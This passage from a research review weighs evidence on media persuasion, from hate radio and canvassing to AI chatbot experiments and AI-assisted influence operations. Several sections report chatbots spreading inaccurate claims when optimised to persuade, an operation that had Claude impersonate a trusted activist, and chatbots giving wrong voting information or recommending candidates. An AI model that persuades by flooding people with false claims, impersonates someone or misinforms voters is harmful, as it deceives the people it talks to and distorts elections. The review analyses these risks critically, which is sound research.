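| General election, within two months of voting | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

The first row implies that contact close to a general election persuades about one voter in 800, and at most about one in 175. The nine new experiments tested doorstep conversations and found an average effect of zero. Opposing campaigns cannot have cancelled out a larger effect, because the experiments contacted people chosen at random, and a rival could not have known whom to target in reply.

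Kalla and Broockman explain the zero for general elections by arguing that voters have already heard the arguments they care about by election day, and use the party label on the ballot to decide most of what remains. Primaries and ballot measures have no such label, so campaigns can have more effect on them. Competition alone cannot explain the zero, because most of the primaries and ballot measures were also competitive. The evidence for ballot measures is good, but the evidence for primaries is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest, because the range includes zero.

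Kalla and Broockman also found two exceptions within general elections. First, campaigns could still persuade voters when the opposing candidate had taken unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had spent heavily on finding the voters who would object to them. Second, in some states, their partner organisation ran large experiments early in the campaign to find out which groups responded, then concentrated on those groups. Kalla and Broockman stress that this takes much more effort than analysing voter databases and works only in some elections.

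The amount of exposure may help explain why radio could change votes when doorstep conversations did not. A leaflet or a visit adds one message to everything else a voter hears, whereas Salem's listeners could tune in every day for years. If half of Salem's listeners would not otherwise have voted Republican, a persuasion rate of 3% means 1.5 votes per 100 listeners, more than ten times the campaign estimate of 0.13 per 100 people contacted.

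The effects of radio also seem to last longer. The effects of early campaign contact had worn off when researchers measured them again, but McRae finds that counties Salem reached early still voted more Republican at least five elections later. But Salem was still broadcasting, so this may reflect continued exposure rather than what people heard in the 1990s.

The radio studies may overestimate the effect. The campaign experiments assigned contact at random, while the radio studies rely on controls to make places comparable. Where the results differ, the experiments deserve more weight for the effect of a single message, but they provide much less evidence about the effect of a trusted source that people choose to listen to every week.

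### People who pass the message on

In several cases, including RTLM and the appeals to the LRA, much of the effect seems to have depended on people who repeated the message or organised others around it. The Nazis appointed "wireless wardens" in towns and villages to organise group listening. Salem worked with churches, and in 1988 a host on one of its stations organised rallies that brought more than 25,000 people to Universal Studios to protest against the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*.

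The East German studies show that people can also organise without much help from a broadcaster. In June 1953, protests spread quickly across the country, and historians gave much of the credit to RIAS, an American-run station in Berlin. Crabtree and colleagues compared municipalities with stronger and weaker RIAS signals and found no evidence that the broadcasts spread the protests. Their results suggest that social ties did more to spread them.

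The study of 1989 reached a similar result using data on 2,734 protests, largely from police and security records. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) reports that counties with and without West German television were about equally likely to have protests. This held before and after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and when the researchers accounted for protests spreading from one county to the next.

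These results count against broad claims that foreign broadcasts start revolutions, but they do not show that the broadcasts had no effect. If people who heard the news on RIAS in one town telephoned relatives in another without reception, both towns might protest, and comparing them would miss the broadcast's effect. In 1989, the areas without West German television were mostly in the north-east and around Dresden, so the comparison depends on a few regions that may have differed in other ways. Kern wrote or co-wrote all three East German studies, so they are not fully independent.

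Local intermediaries seem to matter most for things people do together. In Rwanda, there were no detectable spillovers for violence by individuals. Votes changed in several countries with no sign that local organisers were needed. Where organisers are strong enough, broadcasts may add little. Nazi radio had no significant effect on whether a town's synagogue was attacked in November 1938, probably because the party organised and carried out most of the attacks.

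### Unpublished results and famous disasters

Researchers and journals prefer results that show an effect, which makes published effects too large on average. When Kalla and Broockman asked colleagues for unpublished work, they learned of at least five more experiments that showed no effect and that nobody had written up.

Publishing only statistically significant results can exaggerate an effect. Suppose a broadcast adds 1 pp to a party's vote, and many researchers study it with a standard error of 1 pp. Only about one study in six would find a statistically significant gain. If journals published only those studies, the published estimates would average 2.5 pp, two and a half times the true effect. The exaggeration is worst for noisy studies whose results are barely significant. For the broadcasts, nobody has searched for unpublished results as Kalla and Broockman did, so it is reasonable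 to assume that the true effects are somewhat smaller than the published ones.

The choice of cases is another problem. Yanagizawa-Drott cites a count of nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945 but has village data only for Rwanda, which attracted attention because the killing was enormous and its radio was notorious. If another station called for violence and its listeners ignored it, there would be no massacre to study.

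This does not bias the comparison between Rwandan villages, but it makes the result a poor guide to what the next hostile broadcaster will achieve. Yanagizawa-Drott warns that "only so much can be inferred from one historical case". Danning also cites a study that found less collective violence in parts of Africa with more radios. That study covers radio in general rather than hate radio, and households with radios differ from those without in many ways, but it suggests that the famous cases are not typical.

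To estimate how often hostile broadcasts lead to violence, researchers would need a list of hostile broadcasters chosen without regard to what happened afterwards, and none of these studies uses one. The studies can help estimate how much a broadcast added to violence or votes in a particular place, but not how likely a new broadcast is to cause a disaster.

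## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

In experiments on AI persuasion, researchers recruit people online, randomly assign some of them to talk to a chatbot that argues for a political position, and compare their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. Random assignment solves the identification problem, which the radio studies addressed by using differences in reception caused by terrain. It also nearly closes the gap between reception and exposure, because almost everyone assigned to the chatbot talks to it. The drawbacks are that researchers pay participants for their attention and usually measure the effect within minutes.

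### Conversations about 707 political issues

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults gave 76,977 responses on issues such as health care, immigration and public sector pay. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

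Across all conditions, the chatbots moved people an average of 9.4 points on an agreement scale towards the position they argued for. An average shift of that size could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people changed sides completely. Persuasion rates for radio measure the share of people who changed what they did, so we cannot compare the two directly.

Much of the effect did not require a conversation. Chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved participants' opinions by about 10.5 points, while reading a 200-word argument written by the same model moved them by about 6.9 points.

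Much weaker models could already write persuasive text. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) compared articles from real covert propaganda campaigns with articles that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote to convey the same message. About 24% of Americans who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 44% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47% of those who read an original. GPT-3's articles could match the originals when a person improved the instructions or picked the best articles. This evidence suggests that AI had made propaganda cheaper to write without making it more convincing.

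### Why some chatbots persuaded more than others

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several things at once, including the chatbots' instructions, to see which mattered. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that psychologists and campaigners recommend did worse than the simple instruction. One recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and the other, deep canvassing, draws out the listener's own experiences.

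Instructions that led to more factual claims also led to more persuasion, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight sets of instructions, the 95% range runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

Training for persuasion made some models much more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the best score. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. One small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time. The method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

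Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, which are probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points after OpenAI changed the model's training. So a developer can make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger, perhaps unintentionally.

Personalisation had the smallest effect. Giving the chatbot a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party, added 0.4 points. Earlier results had been mixed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found an advantage for personalised advertisements. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant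 advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic message.

All of these studies tailored arguments about ordinary political issues. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot could prevent backfire by keeping a hateful message away from people likely to object to it.

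### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, using an AI model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

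A chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Chatbots of this kind made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than a reason the chatbots persuaded people. Telling one model to use made-up information did not make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

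### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

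*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects were much larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles.

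Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, the answers shifted by about 2 percentage points. In Canada and Poland, they shifted by roughly 10 points among people who had planned to vote for the other candidate. The larger shift is similar to the persuasion rate for Fox News, although the Fox News rate comes from election results rather than stated voting intentions.

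The researchers suggest that the American effect was small because voters had already heard a lot about Trump. A smaller experiment in Massachusetts supports this. When about 500 residents discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*), so Americans were evidently not hard to persuade in general. Kalla and Broockman found the same contrast between ballot measures and general elections in real campaigns.

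In Canada and Poland, chatbots instructed not to use facts or evidence were much less persuasive. One of the journal's referees objected that these "extremely lobotomizing" instructions also forbade rational argument and critical thinking. Some of the drop in persuasion may therefore have come from making the chatbots argue badly in every respect. In Poland, telling the chatbot not to personalise its arguments made no significant difference.

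In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, but this did not make them more persuasive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Most of these experiments compared AI with no persuasion at all. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders who had money at stake. From October 2025 to May 2026, they had 6,923 people in Britain hold text conversations with an AI model or a human, without knowing which. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

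| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
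| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the best could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first four rows had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it could write. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

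This is stronger evidence for the importance of factual claims than the earlier correlation, because the researchers changed the AI's output themselves. But the limit affected other things besides the number of claims. Participants rated the AI's arguments about 12 points lower, and their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation each fell by 6 to 7 points.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

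The contest favoured the AI in some ways. It was entirely in writing, between strangers, and the software stopped people from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and some of their skill may depend on meeting people in person. The study shows that AI is better at text chat, an important medium for campaigns, but not that it would do better at the doorstep.

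### Frontier models and campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with campaign videos. In August 2025, 12,988 people took part in an experiment on two American policies. Some talked to a chatbot, some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person making the case, and some saw nothing political.

Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5 points. Chatbots also increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. The minimum-wage video appeared as a blank page because of a fault, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points using a result from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih,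 2026) describes two earlier survey experiments in which chatbots and traditional campaign methods were equally persuasive.

The chatbots had more time to make their case. Half of them wrote at least 614 words, which takes over two minutes to read, and participants also had to reply. A campaign that could hold people's attention that long might do better with several videos than with one.

The short video changed answers in a paid survey by 13.5 pp, whereas real campaign contact changed votes on ballot measures by about 3 pp in Kalla and Broockman's review. The issues and types of contact differ, but the gap suggests that paid surveys make political messages look several times more powerful than they are in a campaign. The results for chatbots are probably inflated as well.

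In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 6,157 people, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view:

| Model | Effect (pp) | With a simple instruction | With an instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

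These figures are close to persuasion rates because they are shares of people who all began on the opposite side. They fall within the range for broadcasts, although they too measure people's answers rather than their votes.

The instruction to use facts came word for word from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but here it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. This shows that the advantage of asking for facts depends on the model. With the simple instruction, GPT-5 often suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations with such suggestions. The suggestions may not have caused the larger shifts, because GPT-5 may have proposed action only when the other person already seemed convinced.

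### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured real actions by 14,779 British adults. Chatbots spent about seven minutes trying to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. A signature counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

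The chatbots increased petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, they also increased donations to the organisation behind the petition by 4.9% of the bonus participants could give away.

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. But with 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The strategies also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation with which to detect a correlation.

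The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. The best way to get signatures was to let the chatbot combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when and how they would act.

In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the researchers also measured donations to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so some kinds of information do seem to encourage action.

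None of these results shows that a chatbot could talk someone into joining a militia or denouncing a neighbour, which are much harder and riskier than signing a petition or giving away a few pence.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on Americans' views of the candidates remained after 41 days.

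In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the human-versus-AI experiments. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

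The 1.9-point figure has a 95% range of 0.4 to 3.3, so about 3% to 26% of the original effect lasted. The loss seems to slow over time. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 1% would have been left after five months. This comparison is rough because the follow-ups involved different models and issues.

One conversation in the spring would therefore do little to help a political party in the autumn. Radio stations reached the same listeners every week, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with a persuasive chatbot add up or wear off in the same way.

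### Who changed their minds

In most of the broadcast studies, messages had more effect on people already inclined to accept them, whereas in the AI experiments opponents moved most. The average shift in the 2025 experiments was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. Lin and colleagues also found much larger effects on a candidate's opponents than on supporters. In the contest with human persuaders, 48% of initial opponents ended up supporting the AI's position, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

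Part of this is because people who start with higher ratings have less room to move. If a conversation closes a fifth of the distance between someone's rating and 100, a person who starts at 20 moves 16 points and an equally receptive person who starts at 80 moves only 4. But this cannot explain why opponents moved towards the chatbot's position at all, when some towns and viewers in Germany and Ukraine moved away from the broadcaster's position.

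The sender is a more likely explanation. Those audiences had reason to distrust the broadcaster, whereas the chatbots were polite and had given participants no similar reason for distrust. Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, which fits, although people with little trust in it also changed their views. The subject probably matters too, since most of the experiments were about policies and candidates, not accusations against a minority. Participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a hostile viewer can change the channel.

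The pattern for actions looks more like the one for broadcasts. In the petition experiments, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Nazi radio and VKontakte also increased hostile acts most in places that were already hostile. Some of the apparent conflict between the two sets of studies may therefore come from comparing opinions in one with actions in the other.

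Lin and colleagues report that people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less, with some evidence that the same was true of older people. Gender, education and race made no clear difference. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Radio likewise had less effect in parts of Rwanda and the United States with more schooling or literacy, though these studies compared places, not people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Jillian Fisher describes work suggesting that people more familiar with how AI models work are less susceptible to them.

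There is less evidence about undecided voters, although they often matter most to a campaign. Only 369 of the Americans in the Harris and Trump experiment were independents. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues with nearly 2,900 people under 35 who supported no party. A chatbot that explained the parties' positions taught them a lot but did not lead them to adopt a party. The chatbot was not meant to win them over, so a partisan one might have had more success.

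### What the experiments leave out

The most obvious difference from a real campaign is that participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot and were paid for it. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people in their 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges without losing their payment, but continued for seven on average. This shows that the conversations were engaging once they had started, but not that people would choose to start one. Lin and colleagues accept that getting voters, especially the opponents who responded most, to talk to a campaign's chatbot will be a major challenge.

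Early figures from campaigns suggest how large this problem is. An AI texting company told WNYC that 5–10% of people reply to its messages and that 10–20% of those who reply exchange ten or more, which is 0.5–2% of everyone who gets a text (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). People may also hold the approach against the campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain who were asked to imagine such contact penalized both the attempt to persuade them and the use of AI.

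The experiments also gave each participant only one side in any conversation. Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the study by Lin and colleagues, note that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Even the contests between AI and debaters measured the two sides in separate conversations. Nobody knows how much of a chatbot's effect would remain if an opposing chatbot or a well-informed friend rebutted its arguments the next day.

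Relying on self-reported opinions is another weakness, because participants may give the answer they think the researchers want. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such politeness is hard to reconcile with effects that last for months. This is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but some of the 11 points that disappeared could still have been politeness. Lin and colleagues did not try to check how people voted. They told participants the purpose of the experiment before election day to avoid influencing the election result, which was the ethical choice but left them with only stated intentions.

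There seems to be no published field trial that randomly assigned voters to a persuasive chatbot during a real campaign and then checked official records of what they did. Ash, Galletta and Opocher have registered a randomised trial of an AI tool called BallotBot. Such evidence does exist for ordinary text messages, which raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*.

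None of the main experiments measured hatred or violence. A related Stanford study, *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, measured hostility between parties, but its chatbot was a nonpartisan voter guide. It found that people who used the guide felt less animosity towards the other party. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers test whether a chatbot can make people hate a minority, so evidence on that question will probably have to come from observations outside the laboratory, as it did for radio.

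## AI in elections and influence operations so far

The experiments guaranteed chatbots an audience, usually by paying people to talk to them. In a real election, AI can change votes only if it reaches voters. Most of the evidence from real campaigns shows only that somebody used AI. There is less evidence on how many voters it reached, and almost none on whether it changed their opinions or behaviour.

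AI can reach voters through covert operations, campaigns that text people openly, and chatbots that voters consult. The chatbots have by far the largest audience, although at least one developer, OpenAI, says it tries to keep its own politically neutral.

### Covert operations

AI developers can see what people ask their models to write, so their threat reports are the main source on covert use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included governments, state media, firms that sell influence to clients and an exiled opposition group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes four more operations. OpenAI also reported Chinese campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and a Russian one in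 *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

Both companies rate operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale. In Category 1, the material stays within one community on one platform. In Category 3 it has spread across several platforms, in Category 4 mainstream media have carried it, and in Category 5 prominent people have amplified it. Category 6 operations provoke a policy response or call for violence.

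| Operation | What the operators used AI for | What is known about the audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts; number of listeners unknown | 4 |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Articles and comments | Typical posts got fewer than ten reactions, but some regional news sites ran the articles | 4 |
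| Russian "Rybar" network | Posts and comments | Between 57 and 150,000 views for posts from one batch | 3 |
| Supposed Israeli think tank promoted from Russia | Promotional posts | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | 3 |
| Fake news favouring the Awami League, a party in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on several channels; no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
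| A French advertising agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | No sign that they reached real people | 1 |
| Chinese posts about American AI and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |

The ratings describe where material appeared, not how many people saw it. The Argentinian operation gets the same rating as a radio station that broadcasts every day, because a few regional websites published its articles.

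Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media, including FM radio, the medium RTLM used. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to supply Radio Lengo Songo with material praising Russia and attacking France. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner say the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, set up the station in 2017. The station therefore had a transmitter and an audience long before the operator began using Claude.

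The Rybar case shows how much a post's reach depends on the account that posts it. A single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. An account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one with 827 followers got 57. This was not an experiment, because the tweets differed and the operators may have given the best one to the biggest account. But wording is unlikely to explain a more than 2,000-fold difference in views.

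Of the influence operations OpenAI has disrupted so far, the one it rated highest used AI to write little of its propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was the first operation disrupted by OpenAI that the company placed in Category 5. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for a superior. Much of the centre's published work appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

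The operators also said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they were reporting to a boss and had reason to exaggerate, so the claim needs outside confirmation. An Iranian operation in the same report placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. This is better evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how many people read the articles.

One of Anthropic's cases resembles the persuasion experiments more closely. Operators linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to discuss politics with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. Participants in the experiments didn't know the chatbots they talked to, whereas this one impersonated somebody the contacts trusted. If Coughlin's authority as a priest helped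 him win votes, such impersonation could be more persuasive than anything the experiments tested. The known audience was tiny, though. The operators once sent a fabricated news headline to just over 30 contacts.

### What AI changed at one Russian site

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when an existing propaganda outlet adopted AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it copied articles, with minor edits, from other outlets, mostly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state channel RT. From 20 September it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles instead. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that named GPT-3.

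Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times the earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier period before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. They acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time, such as the operation hiring more staff.

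They also conclude that AI widened the range of topics. Their main measure, the average mix of topics within each article, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. That is weak evidence about the site as a whole, because a site that published the same mixed article every day would also score highly. The change in sources is more convincing. AI could translate Russian articles and add a partisan slant to mainstream ones, so the operators no longer depended on a few sites that already wrote what they wanted.

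The researchers tested persuasiveness by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine. They chose ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI versions were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible. With only ten articles in each set, one unusually strong or weak article could hide a moderate difference. The result still agrees with the earlier experiment on GPT-3.

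The study did not measure how many people read the site or how it affected them. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of social media users repeated, including members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues describe this as one of a dozen or more carefully invented stories. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper. If so, the number of AI-written articles is a poor guide to how many people the operation influenced.

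Other operations show the same pattern. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the analysis company Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence campaigns. They had also looked for the higher quality that researchers had expected AI to bring. An NBC News story on their work, *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025), reports that all nine operations they studied used AI, often badly.

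### Campaigns that text voters

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some candidates openly used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to reach more people. The campaign loads the chatbot with approved material and tells it how to approach voters. The chatbot then records what voters care about and sometimes tries to change their minds.

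Campaigns send text messages partly to persuade, but they also use the replies to shape later messages, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). People in the texting industry disagree about whether AI will transform campaigning or political texts will remain a limited and annoying tool.

According to CBS News, these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day, but a campaign also needs enough people to reply. To hold 5,000 conversations a day for 30 days, or 150,000 in all, a campaign would have to text between 1.5 and 3 million people at the 5–10% reply rate that one texting company reports. A typical congressional district has about 760,000 inhabitants, including children, so a local campaign would run out of voters to text long before it reached the systems' capacity. Many of those who replied would also be supporters, or people asking the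 campaign to stop.

There seems to be no public count of how many voters the chatbots contacted in 2026, and no measurement of their effect on votes or turnout. The reply rates come from a company that sells the service. Campaigns could measure the effect on turnout fairly easily, with a randomised trial and official records of who voted. The effect on vote choice is harder to measure because ballots are secret, so a campaign would have to rely on surveys or randomise whole precincts.

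### Chatbots as voting advisers

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot, whereas general-purpose chatbots already have a large audience. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, though most of them were probably not asking about elections.

Nobody seems to have counted how many American voters ask chatbots about the midterms. The closest figure comes from a Pew Research Center survey cited in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). About half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them. That is roughly a fifth of all adults, or over 50 million people. If one in ten of them asked about the midterms, the total would be over 5 million. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers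 can mislead voters*, also refers to millions.

NPR describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose. Other voters said they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. A slanted answer could matter most in those races, because voters have little other information.

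These chatbots would be propaganda only if somebody shaped their answers to serve an interest, and none of this evidence shows that anyone did. But an accidental bias could also change votes. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select facts that reinforce a user's existing leanings, leaving people more confident without having learned much. This is plausible, and the effect would be hard to find because voters would become surer of their choice without changing it.

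The evidence on factual errors is better. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

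*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The 48% is a maximum and the 13.9% is an average, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem to.

A chatbot that gives the wrong deadline can keep someone from voting without changing what they think, but nobody has measured how often this happened. The voter would have to ask about the deadline, get a misleading answer, fail to check it and then miss the real date. These errors would hurt one party more than another only if its supporters relied more on chatbots or used less accurate ones.

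NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates, and four listed people to vote for when pushed. The test shows that a determined user can get a recommendation, but it did not measure how many voters asked for one or followed it.

### AI and incitement

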